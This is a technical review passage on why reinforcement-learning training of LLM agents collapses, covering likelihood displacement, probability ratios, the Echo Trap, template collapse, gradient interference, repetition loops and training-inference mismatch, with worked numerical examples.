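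The course of a training run can rule out some of these explanations. According to *What Broke & Why*, if training and evaluation use different chat templates, reward rises in training while evaluation scores fall, and format errors appear only in evaluation. Qwen2.5's collapse does not match this pattern, because its reward fell during training. Qwen2.5's template also passed the test that Qwen3's failed. A mismatch between the tokens the model generated and those used in the update would fit the curves better, and checking for one would require comparing the two sequences.

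## Failures that appear first, or only, in other measurements

Training can be failing while an agent's text still looks normal. In some runs, the model's probabilities, the size of its updates or the spread of its rewards change long before the text does. In others, the agent keeps writing clean sentences and valid tool calls, but its reasoning has little to do with the task.

### Falling likelihood in search agents

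Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, measured how probable an agent's correct attempts were at different points in training. They followed the *Search-R1* setup, using base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at three and seven billion parameters. All four models collapsed within 300 steps with ordinary GRPO.

The researchers were looking for likelihood displacement, in which the probability of correct trajectories stalls or falls when the update is meant to raise it. In the run they describe in most detail, this probability was nearly constant at first, while reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120, the probability declined slowly. Reward kept rising, and the gradients, which determine how far each update moves the model's parameters, stayed about the same size. After step 120, the probability dropped sharply and the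 gradients grew rapidly until they exploded. Reward began to fall before the explosion.

Reward can rise while individual correct attempts become less probable, because reward depends on the total probability of all the texts that succeed, whereas the likelihood measure is an average over individual texts. Suppose an agent answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time, always in the same words. Later it uses six correct wordings, each with a probability of 12 per cent. Its success rate has risen to 72 per cent, but each correct text it writes now has a probability of 12 per cent instead of 60. A slow decline in likelihood could therefore mean only that the agent has found more ways to succeed.

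Deng and colleagues ran a second test on the first 50 training questions. They generated eight attempts at each question and kept the questions that had both correct and incorrect attempts. For each of these, they applied a single GRPO update, compared the log-likelihood of the correct attempts before and after it, and then reset the model. The update should have made these attempts more probable, but at checkpoints between steps 120 and 140 it made them less probable for more than half of the questions. Greater variety in what the model samples cannot account for the fall, because the texts were the same before and after the update. However, the test covered only one model and at most 50 questions.

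Entropy rose slowly and then surged, as in the eruptions that Li and colleagues observed, but the agents' response length and share of valid searches stayed nearly constant. Monitoring only format errors would have given little warning. The search count may also be an insensitive measure, since the three-billion-parameter base model made one search per question throughout its training with ordinary GRPO and so had little room to change.

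Nonsensical text appeared late. At step 140, one agent had to name the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*. In a failed attempt, its reasoning became nonsense such as "Counting characteristics not overwhelming once unless correcting title insignifiably lightly." The sentences in this passage all differ, so its duplication ratio would be close to zero. The attempt did break the search format, and the environment returned a reminder of the rules. The agent then made a valid search but answered "The first-person narrator" instead of Sam-I-Am.

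A successful attempt at the same question also contained slightly odd wording. The agent said it would "seek this information thusly", then searched correctly and gave the right answer. The attempt earned full reward, followed the required format and repeated no sentences, although the model was already close to collapse.

The three-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.2 failed without producing either sign. Under ordinary GRPO it never learned to search. It reasoned briefly and answered from memory, so it made no tool calls that could be malformed. Its accuracy averaged 21.2 per cent over seven sets of questions. When Deng and colleagues changed the training objective to protect the likelihood of good attempts, the model learned to search and averaged 37.4 per cent.

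### Probability ratios that warn of collapse

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, found a warning sign in the probabilities of single tokens. They trained models to answer mathematics problems in a single turn without tools. Training software usually makes a few updates with each batch of attempts before generating a new one. Tian and colleagues made 1,024 updates with each batch, so the model became very different from the version that had generated the attempts.

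The probability ratio measures this movement for one token:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here *a<sub>t</sub>* is the token, *s<sub>t</sub>* is the text before it, π<sub>θ</sub> is the current policy and β is the policy that generated the attempt. A ratio of 1 means the token's probability has not changed. When GRPO clipped this ratio to the usual band of 0.8 to 1.2, the model learned without collapsing but reached a lower accuracy, because clipping removed much of the learning signal. With a much wider band of 0 to 5, it learned quickly and then collapsed.

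Before the collapse, the average ratio of tokens with negative advantage fell sharply, while in stable runs it stayed close to 1. Training is supposed to make such tokens less probable, but in the failing runs it had reduced their probability far too much.

To find the harmful updates, the researchers marked each token that had a negative advantage and a ratio below 0.0001. At that ratio, a token that had a probability of 50 per cent when the model wrote it would now have a probability below 0.005 per cent. Leaving these tokens out of the update did not prevent collapse, but leaving out the tokens that came after them did.

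Each token's ratio takes the preceding tokens as given, so it doesn't reflect how unlikely those tokens have become. Suppose a model once began 30 per cent of its solutions with "Guess", and training has made that opening almost impossible. The ratio for "Guess" is now tiny, so that token has little effect on the update. The words after it may still have ratios near 1, because the model would continue as before if it ever wrote "Guess" again. Clipping doesn't limit their effect, so training keeps changing the probabilities of text that follows an opening the model almost never uses. A very low ratio on one token is therefore a warning about the rest of the response.

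Extreme ratios may be of little use as a warning in ordinary agent training. When Tian and colleagues made four updates per batch, a common choice, no token crossed the threshold. Deng and colleagues' search runs collapsed even though their batch sizes imply only two updates per batch, so the absence of extreme ratios is not good evidence that a run is safe.

### The Echo Trap

Wang and colleagues, who built the RAGEN training system, saw agents start to repeat fixed phrases from one attempt to the next. The clearest case was a game with two options, which had symbolic names such as Phoenix and Dragon. The safe option always gave a reward of 0.15, while the risky one gave 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. Early in training, a half-billion-parameter model wrote varied reasoning about what the names might mean and which option would give the higher reward. Later its responses became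 nearly identical. Wang and colleagues call this failure the Echo Trap.

The Echo Trap can occur without raising the sentence duplication ratio. If an agent writes "Dragon offers the higher reward" once in each of 100 responses, no sentence occurs twice within a response. Counting sentences across all 100 responses would reveal the repetition.

The researchers looked for earlier signs in the standard deviation of reward among attempts at the same task. They trained agents on the game and on two puzzles, FrozenLake and Sokoban. In FrozenLake the agent crosses slippery ice without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban it pushes boxes onto targets. The figures below are from training with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that uses a second network to predict reward instead of comparing attempts within a group.

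| Task | Spread of reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 |
| Two-option game | Reaches its lowest point at about step 70 | Peaks at about step 120 |
| Sokoban | Collapses at about step 10 | Collapses at about step 10 |

The spread gave 50 steps of warning on FrozenLake and none on Sokoban. In the two-option game, the spread reached its lowest point while reward was still rising, so stopping the run then would have sacrificed some performance.

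A fall in spread is also ambiguous, because spread falls both when nearly all attempts succeed and when nearly all fail. On FrozenLake, it fell when performance was near its best, so the fall alone could have been mistaken for a sign of mastery.

Gradients spiked at step 90 on FrozenLake, step 110 on Sokoban and step 170 in the two-option game. Wang and colleagues consider a run unlikely to recover after such a spike. On FrozenLake, the spike coincided with the fall in reward, so it could confirm the collapse but not predict it.

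Neither a rise nor a fall in entropy is enough to identify the Echo Trap. Entropy fell steadily in a healthy GRPO run on FrozenLake, but rose quickly or moved erratically in failing GRPO runs on the other two tasks. Yet the researchers also list a drop in entropy among the signs of the Echo Trap.

The agents' reasoning also became shorter. In Sokoban its average length fell from 307 tokens to about 90 over 200 steps, and in the two-option game it fell from 66 to 18. By then, reasoning barely improved the Sokoban agent's success rate. The agent solved 21.5 per cent of puzzles with reasoning and 20.7 per cent when Wang and colleagues trained it without any. Shorter responses have fewer sentences to repeat, so the duplication ratio could improve as the reasoning shrinks.

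### Reasoning that hardly depends on the task

The two-option game cannot show whether an agent's reasoning still responds to its task, because every round poses much the same problem. *RAGEN-2*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, examines this in more varied environments, including mathematics, web shopping and programming. It uses the term "template collapse" for reasoning that varies between attempts at the same task but hardly changes from one task to another. The researchers' summary for a general audience compares such an agent to a student who memorizes a fill-in-the-blank essay and uses it for every question.

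The measure they use is mutual information, which is how much a piece of reasoning reveals about the task that produced it. If *X* is the task and *Z* is the reasoning, then

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The total variety of the reasoning, *H*(*Z*), is the sum of the mutual information between the task and the reasoning, *I*(*X*;*Z*), and the variety that remains within each task, *H*(*Z* | *X*). The entropy that researchers usually monitor corresponds to this within-task variety.

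Suppose a shopping agent has to buy boots, a lamp, a kettle or a tent, and all four tasks are equally common. Before template collapse, it begins each task with one of two sentences about that product. For the kettle, these are "The kettle must hold two litres" and "I need a kettle under $40". After the collapse, it begins every task with either "I will compare the options carefully" or "Let me find the best match". Both before and after, it chooses between the two sentences at random.

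| | Before template collapse | After template collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Variety within each task | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mutual information | 1.39 | 0 |
| Total variety | 2.08 | 0.69 |
| Chance of guessing the task from the sentence | 100% | 25% |
| Sentence duplication ratio | 0% | 0% |

The agent's entropy within each task and its duplication ratio have not changed, so only a comparison between tasks reveals the problem. Conversely, an agent that writes "I should check that the boots are waterproof" four times in one response has a high duplication ratio, but its reasoning still clearly belongs to a request for boots.

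Real reasoning is too varied for an exact calculation, so the researchers estimate mutual information from a batch of attempts. For each piece of reasoning, they use the model to calculate its probability given each task in the batch. They then count how often the true task gives the highest probability. With 64 tasks, reasoning that contains no information about its task would match the true task 1.56 per cent of the time.

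A finer version takes the text's log-probability under the true task and subtracts the logarithm of its average probability over all the tasks. In the shopping example, a sentence that the agent writes only for kettles scores 1.39, and one that is equally probable under all four tasks scores zero. *RAGEN-2* also divides by the length of the text. The calculation needs no second model, but it leaves out the agent's actions, so an agent whose reasoning is generic but whose clicks are well chosen would still score badly.

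In agents trained without any countermeasure, mutual information fell before the success rate did. In some runs, almost all outputs were correctly formatted while mutual information was low, so counting malformed outputs would have missed the failure.

In the training curves that the paper presents as its main example, entropy spikes as mutual information declines, although the abstract describes entropy as stable during template collapse. Someone monitoring entropy would have noticed a change in that run, but might have taken it for healthy exploration because the entropy curve doesn't show that the extra variety is unrelated to the task.

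*RAGEN-2* also compares these measures with success over many runs, using Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to +1. Success correlated moderately with the best estimate of mutual information (+0.39) and very weakly with the entropy measures (−0.11 to −0.14). Part of the correlation with mutual information may come from how the researchers chose the runs. Some runs used a filter on the training tasks that tends to raise both mutual information and success, so the two would rise together even if neither affected the other.

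Reasoning became shorter in all eight training runs for which the paper plots its length, including a Sokoban run with the filter meant to prevent template collapse. Shorter reasoning therefore doesn't distinguish template collapse from more successful training.

### Low reward variance as an explanation

*RAGEN-2* traces template collapse to tasks on which every attempt earns nearly the same reward. It divides an update into two parts. The first comes from differences in reward between attempts at the same task. The second comes from regularization, which here means the penalty for moving away from the reference model and a bonus for high entropy. If the algorithm does not divide advantages by the group's spread, the first part obeys

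$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x) \rVert \le C\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)}$$

where *g*<sub>task</sub>(*x*) is the part of the gradient that comes from reward on task *x*, Var(*R* | *x*) is the variance of reward on that task, and *C* depends on how strongly the model's parameters affect the probabilities of its attempts. When the variance is close to zero, reward contributes almost nothing, and regularization determines most of the update. The researchers argue that regularization acts in the same way on every task and so gradually removes the differences between them.

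The first step was checked by sorting tasks into six groups by reward variance. The gradient from reward grew with the variance, while the gradient from regularization stayed about the same.

They then trained four models, each with three billion parameters, on Sokoban. At each step, every model attempted a batch of puzzles but learned from only a quarter of them, chosen by reward variance.

| Puzzles used for the update | Success | Mutual information estimate | Entropy |
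|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The models that learned from low-variance puzzles solved about half as many puzzles as the others, and their reasoning revealed less about the puzzle. Entropy was nearly the same where mutual information was highest and where it was lowest. Because the researchers controlled which puzzles each model learned from, these results are better evidence that low variance harms training than the correlations are.

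It is much weaker evidence that regularization does the harm. The penalty for moving away from the reference model pulls the agent towards a model whose reasoning presumably still depends on the task. *RAGEN-2* argues in an appendix that a policy close to its reference must have similar mutual information. In the training curves, mutual information fell sharply in the run without any countermeasure but held steady in runs that used either kind of regularization as the countermeasure. If regularization were erasing the differences between tasks, more of it should have lowered mutual information further.

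Noise is a more convincing explanation, and the researchers include it in their account as a separate part of the update. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which magnifies tiny differences, such as the penalty for one malformed action among eight failed WebShop attempts. Updates based on such chance differences could weaken the link between task and reasoning even without regularization. In a FrozenLake experiment, mutual information fell steadily as the researchers made the agent's moves more random, which fits this explanation.

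## Explanations of why the text degrades

Low reward variance may explain reasoning that ignores the task, but it doesn't explain why an agent would write the same sentence four times or end its turn in the middle of a tool call. Li and colleagues give the most detailed explanation of such text. They argue that training a model to avoid failed attempts can also make good attempts less probable and shift probability to outputs that used to be rare. Deng and colleagues reach a similar result for search agents. Other researchers have studied how repetition sustains itself once it starts, and how small numerical errors in training software can make a run collapse.

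### How suppressing failures can raise entropy

The gradient of an attempt's log-likelihood is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that attempt more probable. If two attempts have gradients that point in similar directions, making one less probable also makes the other less probable. Li and colleagues call this gradient interference. They measure it by the inner product of the two gradients, which is positive when the directions are similar and negative when they are opposed.

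Their Lemma 3.1 splits the inner product into two parts. For one token from each of two attempts, it is

$$\langle g, g' \rangle = \langle e_y - p,\; e_{y'} - p' \rangle\,\langle h, h' \rangle + (\text{rest of the network})$$

The hidden state *h* is a list of numbers the model computes from the text so far, and *p* is the list of next-token probabilities it derives from *h*. The list *e<sub>y</sub>* has a 1 for the token the model wrote and a 0 for every other token. Primes mark the second attempt. For whole attempts, the lemma sums these terms over every pair of tokens.

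Similar hidden states make ⟨*h*, *h'*⟩ large, which magnifies any interference, but the tokens determine whether the interference is harmful. Suppose a shopping agent is equally likely to write "Buy" or "Back", and two attempts reach this point with identical hidden states of length 1. If both attempts write "Buy", the first part of the formula is +0.5, so penalizing the failed attempt also makes the successful one less probable. If the failed attempt writes "Back" instead, the value is −0.5, and penalizing it makes the successful one more probable. The harm therefore comes from text that successful and failed attempts share, and it shrinks when the agent is confident in that text. If the agent writes "Buy" 99 per cent of the time, the value when both attempts write it is only 0.0002.

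Lemma 3.2 adds up these effects over a group of *G* attempts:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \eta\sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j c_j$$

Here η is the learning rate, *A<sub>j</sub>* is the advantage of attempt *j*, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is its alignment, the average inner product of its gradient with the gradients of all the attempts in the group. Suppose two successes have advantages of 1 and alignments of 1, while two failures have advantages of −1 and alignments of 3. The sum is 1 + 1 − 3 − 3 = −4, so the average log-likelihood of the four attempts falls. If all four alignments were equal, the sum would be zero, because the advantages cancel out. The failures must therefore be more strongly aligned with the group than the successes are for the average to fall, and similarity alone is not enough.

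The group's average includes the failures, which training is supposed to suppress, so it can fall without the successful attempts becoming less probable. The same alignments of 1, 1, 3 and 3 can arise in very different ways. In the table below, the two successes have identical gradients, as do the two failures, and η is 1.

| Change in log-likelihood | Successes and failures have unrelated gradients | Their gradients point the same way |
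|---|---|---|
| Each success | +4 | −2 |
| Each failure | −12 | −6 |
| Group average | −4 | −4 |

The update works as intended when the gradients are unrelated, but when they point the same way, it suppresses every attempt in the group, including the good ones. A corollary in the paper shows that this happens if all the gradients point in similar directions and those of the failures are considerably longer (three times as long in the example).

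Probabilities have to sum to one, so if every sampled attempt becomes less probable, some outputs that the model did not sample must become more probable. Lemma 3.3 connects this to entropy:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\log \pi(y),\; \frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y)\right)$$

Entropy rises if probable outputs tend to lose log-likelihood while improbable ones gain it. Suppose a policy produces a good attempt with a probability of 0.8 and two kinds of bad attempt with a probability of 0.1 each. If training flattens these probabilities to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, entropy rises from 0.64 to 0.95 and each kind of bad attempt becomes twice as likely. The chance that a group of eight attempts includes a particular kind of bad attempt rises from 57 to 83 per cent. Flattening also makes rare good outputs more common, so the same process can help an agent explore.

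### Whether these conditions hold in training

The lemmas state what would happen under certain conditions, so the explanation depends on measurements. The most direct measurement comes from Llama 3.2 3B on WebShop. Just before an entropy eruption, the gradients of attempts with negative advantages were more strongly aligned with the rest of their group. Just after it, this pattern was much weaker and had partly reversed. The timing fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only one eruption, and the table above shows why strongly aligned failures could be harmless.

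Attempt length could also produce this pattern. An attempt's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so an agent that keeps browsing the shop until it runs out of steps may have a larger gradient than one that buys the right boots in four steps. Failures would then have higher alignments even if their hidden states were no more similar to the rest of the group's. Dividing each gradient by the number of tokens in the attempt would help separate the effect of length from that of similarity.

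Li and colleagues also plotted the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over each response. Correct and wrong attempts overlapped heavily in ALFWorld, WebShop and search. Agent attempts formed much tighter clusters than responses to UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat prompts. Some of this difference is expected, because WebShop requests resemble one another far more than general chat prompts do. The lemmas concern attempts at a single task, so a fairer comparison would measure similarity within each task. It would also include mathematics problems, because the researchers want to explain why entropy erupts in agents but usually not in single-turn mathematics.

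Lemma 3.3 is an exact identity, but it adds little evidence about causes, because the fall in likelihood and the rise in entropy partly measure the same thing. The researchers also didn't calculate the covariance directly, but inferred that it is negative because the likelihood of valid attempts falls.

### Correct searches in failed attempts

Deng and colleagues prove a theorem about the likelihood of a single correct attempt, which avoids the ambiguity of a group average. The log-likelihood of a correct attempt rises more slowly, or falls, as this quantity grows:

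$$\mathcal{G} = p^{-}\sum \alpha^{-}\langle h, h^{-}\rangle \;-\; p^{+}\sum \alpha^{+}\langle h, h^{+}\rangle$$

The hidden state *h* comes from the correct attempt, *h*<sup>−</sup> from wrong attempts and *h*<sup>+</sup> from correct ones. The factors α compare tokens as the first inner product in Lemma 3.1 does, and *p*<sup>−</sup> and *p*<sup>+</sup> weight the wrong and correct attempts. In both papers, the cause is therefore wrong attempts that resemble correct ones. The theorem covers only interference that comes directly from hidden states, whereas Lemma 3.1 also has a term for the rest of the network.

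Deng and colleagues add that wrong attempts do more damage when the model assigns them a low probability. In the example of "Buy", the interference was 2,500 times greater at a probability of 50 per cent than at 99 per cent. In one of their runs, wrong attempts were consistently less probable than correct ones after step 80. This could start what they call a death spiral, in which falling likelihood makes the model less confident, lower confidence strengthens the harmful part of the next update, and likelihood falls faster. They define this pattern formally, but the theorem doesn't prove that training must enter it.

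The paper's best evidence concerns the first search in each attempt. It counts a failed attempt's first search as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a successful attempt. The first search was correct in about half of failed attempts at step 110 and about 60 per cent at step 140. GRPO penalizes these correct searches along with the rest of the attempt. As they became more common, the likelihood of the first action fell faster than that of the second.

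One question was who won the 2015 grand final of Australia's National Rugby League. In two attempts, the agent sent nearly the same query and retrieved almost the same text. The answer "North Queensland Cowboys" succeeded but "North Queensland" failed, so the update penalized the search in the failed attempt along with the answer. That attempt also contained the sentence "Bespoken search seem to be fitting solution here", so some of the penalty was warranted.

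Training can also penalize control tokens that the model uses correctly. Suppose two successful attempts make five tool calls each with an advantage of +1.73, and six failed attempts make ten calls each with an advantage of −0.58. The advantages over all 70 calls sum to about −17, even though every control token is in the right place. Tokens that the model is almost certain to produce have some protection because their gradients are very small. Control tokens would be more vulnerable once the model had become unsure where to put them.

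Deng and colleagues also blame the unfamiliar text that tools return. A search result may be unlike anything the model would write, which makes the model's predictions of what comes next less certain. In the three- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the likelihood of the agent's own text fell as the number of search rounds increased. Unfamiliar text can explain why the second action initially had a lower likelihood than the first, but it doesn't directly explain the steep fall in the first action's likelihood, because the agent writes that action before it sees any search results.

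### How reward can preserve bad text

Once an agent has begun to write bad text, reward can reinforce it. In the earlier WebShop group of three clean successes, one malformed success and four failures, the malformed success received almost the same advantage as a clean one. If the penalty of 0.1 applies to every malformed action, even a success with nine such actions would have a reward of 9.1 and an advantage of +0.86.

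This leniency conflicts with an assumption in the explanation of the first phase of training, when agents learn the required format. Li and colleagues assume in Lemma A.1 that reward is the product of two scores, one for format and one for the answer, so any format error reduces the reward to zero. Their experiments only subtract a tenth of a point. The two rules treat the malformed success in the example in opposite ways:

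| Reward rule | Reward of the malformed success | Its advantage | Advantage of a clean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A format error cancels the reward (Lemma A.1) | 0 | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| A format error costs 0.1 (the experiments) | 9.9 | +0.985 | +1.005 |

Under the lemma's rule, reward would correct malformed calls whenever some attempts in the group were clean and successful. The explanation of how bad habits persist therefore applies to malformed calls only because the experiments used the more lenient rule. Repeated sentences can persist under both rules, since neither penalizes them.

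The lemma's proof also doesn't fully establish its conclusion, that learning the format dominates the early updates if the model is worse at the format than at the task. The proof compares the weights on two terms of the gradient but not the sizes of the terms, so the term with the larger weight could still contribute less to the update. The observed surge in valid actions is better evidence for the conclusion.

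### Flattening and concentration on control tokens

The collapse that Hao and colleagues observed looks like the opposite failure, because a policy that nearly always writes the same two control tokens has very low entropy. They attribute it to a lack of supervision over the structure of tool calls, but they don't derive why reward would favour these particular tokens.

The same update rule can either flatten or concentrate the probability distribution over next tokens. Suppose the next token has three options, with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The update penalizes one of them with a step size of 1 and can adjust each token's score freely.

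| | Likely token | First rare token | Second rare token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.64 |
| After penalizing the likely token | 0.748 | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.74 |
| After penalizing the second rare token | 0.922 | 0.057 | 0.021 | 0.32 |

Penalizing the most likely token flattens the distribution, while penalizing a rare token shifts most of the probability it loses to the most likely one. If failed attempts contain many confident, correct steps, such as good searches, training may flatten the policy at those steps. If they contain scattered errors, training may concentrate the policy on tokens that were already likely. This makes the problem worse when the most likely token is a misplaced end-of-turn marker. A real update changes parameters that all tokens share, so this reasoning gives only the direction of the effect.

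Flattening and concentration could also be successive stages of one failure. A flattened policy could have produced the stray markers that Hao and colleagues saw before the nearly empty outputs, then concentrated on the shortest of its bad outputs. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that a policy can concentrate on corrupted but successful attempts after an eruption. But in their account the likelihood of correct attempts recovers at that stage, whereas Qwen2.5 on BFCL-V3 ended with a score of zero.

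The two studies used different models, tasks and penalties for diverging from the reference model, so they may have observed different failures. A policy could also have high entropy on prose while having very low entropy on control tokens, and an average over all tokens would hide the difference. Measuring entropy separately for each throughout a BFCL-V3 run would distinguish between these possibilities.

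### Repetition that sustains itself

Language models repeated themselves long before anyone trained them as agents. Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to this repetition in 2020, when they showed that models often produce generic, repetitive text if the software favours the most probable words. Xu and colleagues found in 2022 that a sentence becomes more probable each time it occurs in the text. In 2023 another group found that models repeat more when their training data contains more repetition. The problem became less severe as models and data improved, then returned with models that write long chains of reasoning.

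In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on competition mathematics. When the software always chose the most probable token, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30 per cent of its responses. The larger model whose answers it had learned to imitate looped in only 4 per cent. They concluded that loops come largely from imperfect learning.

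They demonstrated one way this can happen with a small model that learned to find paths through a graph. At a junction with five exits, the training examples took the correct exit 70 per cent of the time and returned to the start 30 per cent of the time. If the model has not learned to distinguish the correct exit, it divides the 70 per cent among all five, giving each 14 per cent. Returning to the start is then the most probable move, so a model that always picks the likeliest option keeps going back. Similarly, if a shopping agent cannot identify which of five pairs of boots is waterproof, restating the requirement might be its most probable next step.

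The graph experiment also showed how a loop can strengthen. Pipis and colleagues replaced one training example in a thousand with a trace that went back and forth endlessly between the start and the junction. The model's behaviour at the beginning of a path hardly changed, but once it had begun to loop, its probability of returning to the start climbed towards 1. Without the looping examples, this probability stayed roughly constant.

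*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) measured the effect in eleven open models by repeating passages up to 200 times. The probability of continuing the repetition rose steeply over the first few copies and then usually kept rising slowly. Even small increases matter because a model must reproduce every token to repeat a sentence. For a sentence of ten tokens, a probability of 90 per cent per token gives a 35 per cent chance of another copy. At 99 per cent per token the chance is 90 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it is 99 per cent.

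Loops were also more common in structured output, such as tables and JSON records, which resembles the tool calls that agents write. With the developers' recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21 per cent of its responses to structured prompts and none to prose prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 16 and 7 per cent.

This explains how one accidental repeat can fill a response, but it does not fit well with an entropy eruption. Looping is most common at low temperatures, whereas Li and colleagues sampled their training attempts at a temperature of 1.0. A higher-entropy policy should also escape loops more easily. In Chen and Wang's tests with no restriction on unlikely tokens, Qwen3-4B looped until it reached the length limit in 53 of 360 structured responses at a temperature of 0.6, but in 24 at 1.0. For Llama, the number fell from 40 to 0.

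The two could be reconciled if an eruption makes accidental first repeats more common and the model's tendency to copy then continues the repetition. Reward could strengthen that tendency whenever an attempt containing repeats succeeds. No one has tested this sequence during agent training. If it occurs, loops, unlike most rare text, could become more frequent at the lower temperature of 0.4 that Li and colleagues used for validation.

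### Disagreement between sampling and training software

Reinforcement learning usually uses one program to generate attempts quickly and another to calculate updates. Both load the same parameters, but they do the arithmetic differently, so rounding can lead them to assign different probabilities to the same token after the same text. Researchers call this training–inference mismatch. Unlike the tokenization errors described earlier, it occurs even when both programs process exactly the same tokens.

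Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) brought the problem to wide attention in the blog post *When Speed Kills Stability*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base to reason with tools over several turns, and all four of their GRPO runs failed. Gradients suddenly exploded after stable learning, and the standard remedies did not help. Some runs made only one update per batch, so outdated attempts could not be the cause. This led the researchers to suspect the software, although their reasoning can't rule out causes that nobody considered. They have since revised the post to limit its claims to the runs that support them. In a follow-up, Li and Liu (2025) argue that mismatch can bias updates in the wrong direction or make them so noisy that learning stalls.

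The later paper *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduced VeXact, a program that generates attempts whose probabilities exactly match those of the training software. To isolate the effect of the mismatch, the researchers compared VeXact with vLLM in otherwise identical runs on mathematics problems. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch, the vLLM run began to deteriorate after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, while the VeXact run reached 0.753.

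The study then used GRPO to train a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters. GRPO needs to know how probable each token was when the model wrote it. The training software can recalculate this probability or take the figure from the sampling software, and the researchers tried both:

| Source of the old probabilities | Training reward |
|---|---|
| No mismatch (VeXact) | Stays at about 0.93 |
| Recalculated by the training software | Falls from 0.87 to about 0.40, partly recovers, then drops to near zero after step 1,665 |
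| Taken from the sampling software | Falls to about 0.4 |

Recalculating the token probabilities distorts the update because the new values do not describe the sampling software, which wrote the text. Using the original values avoids this error, but the update still improves the model as the training software computes it, and the improvement may not carry over to the sampling software. In a small test, 17.3 per cent of token probabilities moved opposite to the direction indicated by their advantages, compared with none when VeXact was used.

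These experiments are strong evidence that mismatch can cause a collapse by itself. They provide little evidence about whether it causes repeated sentences or misplaced markers, because the models solved mathematics problems without calling tools and the study tracked reward, gradients and probabilities instead of the text. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that handles text, images and sound, suggests a possible link. In its training runs, a severe mismatch on a few tokens, or even one, often triggered the collapse of a whole sequence. The sampling software might give such a token a probability above 40 per cent while the training software gave it about 1 per cent. The report does not identify the affected tokens, but if one were an end-of-turn marker, a single numerical error could cut off a tool call.

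Mismatch may be a result of failing training as well as a cause. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that mismatch changed during training and that smaller updates suppressed it, which would not happen if it were a constant background error. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) argues that distorted token weights push training towards spurious goals, and that this widens the mismatch. A rise in mismatch just before a collapse therefore doesn't show whether the mismatch or the training failure came first.

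Mismatch does not explain every plateau. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) trained a model to write fast programs for graphics processors over several turns. Rejecting attempts with a large mismatch prevented an early collapse but did not substantially raise the plateau in performance.

Deng and colleagues object that mismatch doesn't explain why PPO is usually more stable than GRPO in search training, since both algorithms face the same numerical errors. This shows that mismatch alone is not always enough to cause a collapse, but GRPO might still be more sensitive to it. Mismatch could also have partly caused the falling likelihood they observed, by distorting the updates. Training the same search agents with VeXact would show whether likelihood still falls when the two programs agree exactly.

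## Experiments that remove a suspected cause

The comparison with VeXact tested an explanation by removing the suspected cause. Other researchers have tried to remove other suspected causes: the similarity between good and bad attempts, the falling likelihood of good attempts, the lack of correct examples, and attempts that break down partway. All of the remedies prevented some collapses, but most change several things at once, and few of the researchers counted repeated sentences or misplaced markers afterwards.

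### Separating successes from failures

Li and colleagues blame entropy eruptions on the similarity between the hidden states of successful and failed attempts. Their remedy, SEAL (Separation-Enhanced Agent Learning), adds a small classifier that reads the hidden state at each token and estimates the probability *p<sub>i,t</sub>* that the token belongs to a successful attempt. Training then minimises

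$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} - \frac{\alpha}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big[z_i \log p_{i,t} + (1-z_i)\log(1-p_{i,t})\Big]$$

where *z<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if attempt *i* succeeded and 0 if it failed, *T<sub>i</sub>* is its number of tokens, and α is the weight of the new term. A token from a successful attempt adds 0.11 to the sum if the classifier gives it a probability of 90 per cent, and 2.3 if the classifier gives it 10 per cent. The term also changes the agent's own parameters, so the agent learns hidden states that are easier to classify. The finished agent does not need the classifier and costs no more to run.

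With SEAL, Li and colleagues obtained higher success rates in all 16 comparisons on ALFWorld and WebShop, which covered four models and two training algorithms. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be chance, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers repeated four of the GRPO comparisons over three runs, and the gain shrank each time:

| Model and environment | Gain in a single run (percentage points) | Gain in the three-run average |
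|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, WebShop | 14.45 | 9.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, WebShop | 3.13 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ALFWorld | 4.68 | 2.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ALFWorld | 2.81 | 1.20 |

Llama's success rate on WebShop rose from 67.11 to 76.95 per cent, with spreads of 4.11 and 3.12 points, so its gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Qwen's rose only from 76.95 to 77.73 per cent, with spreads of 1.81 and 1.17 points, and could easily be noise.

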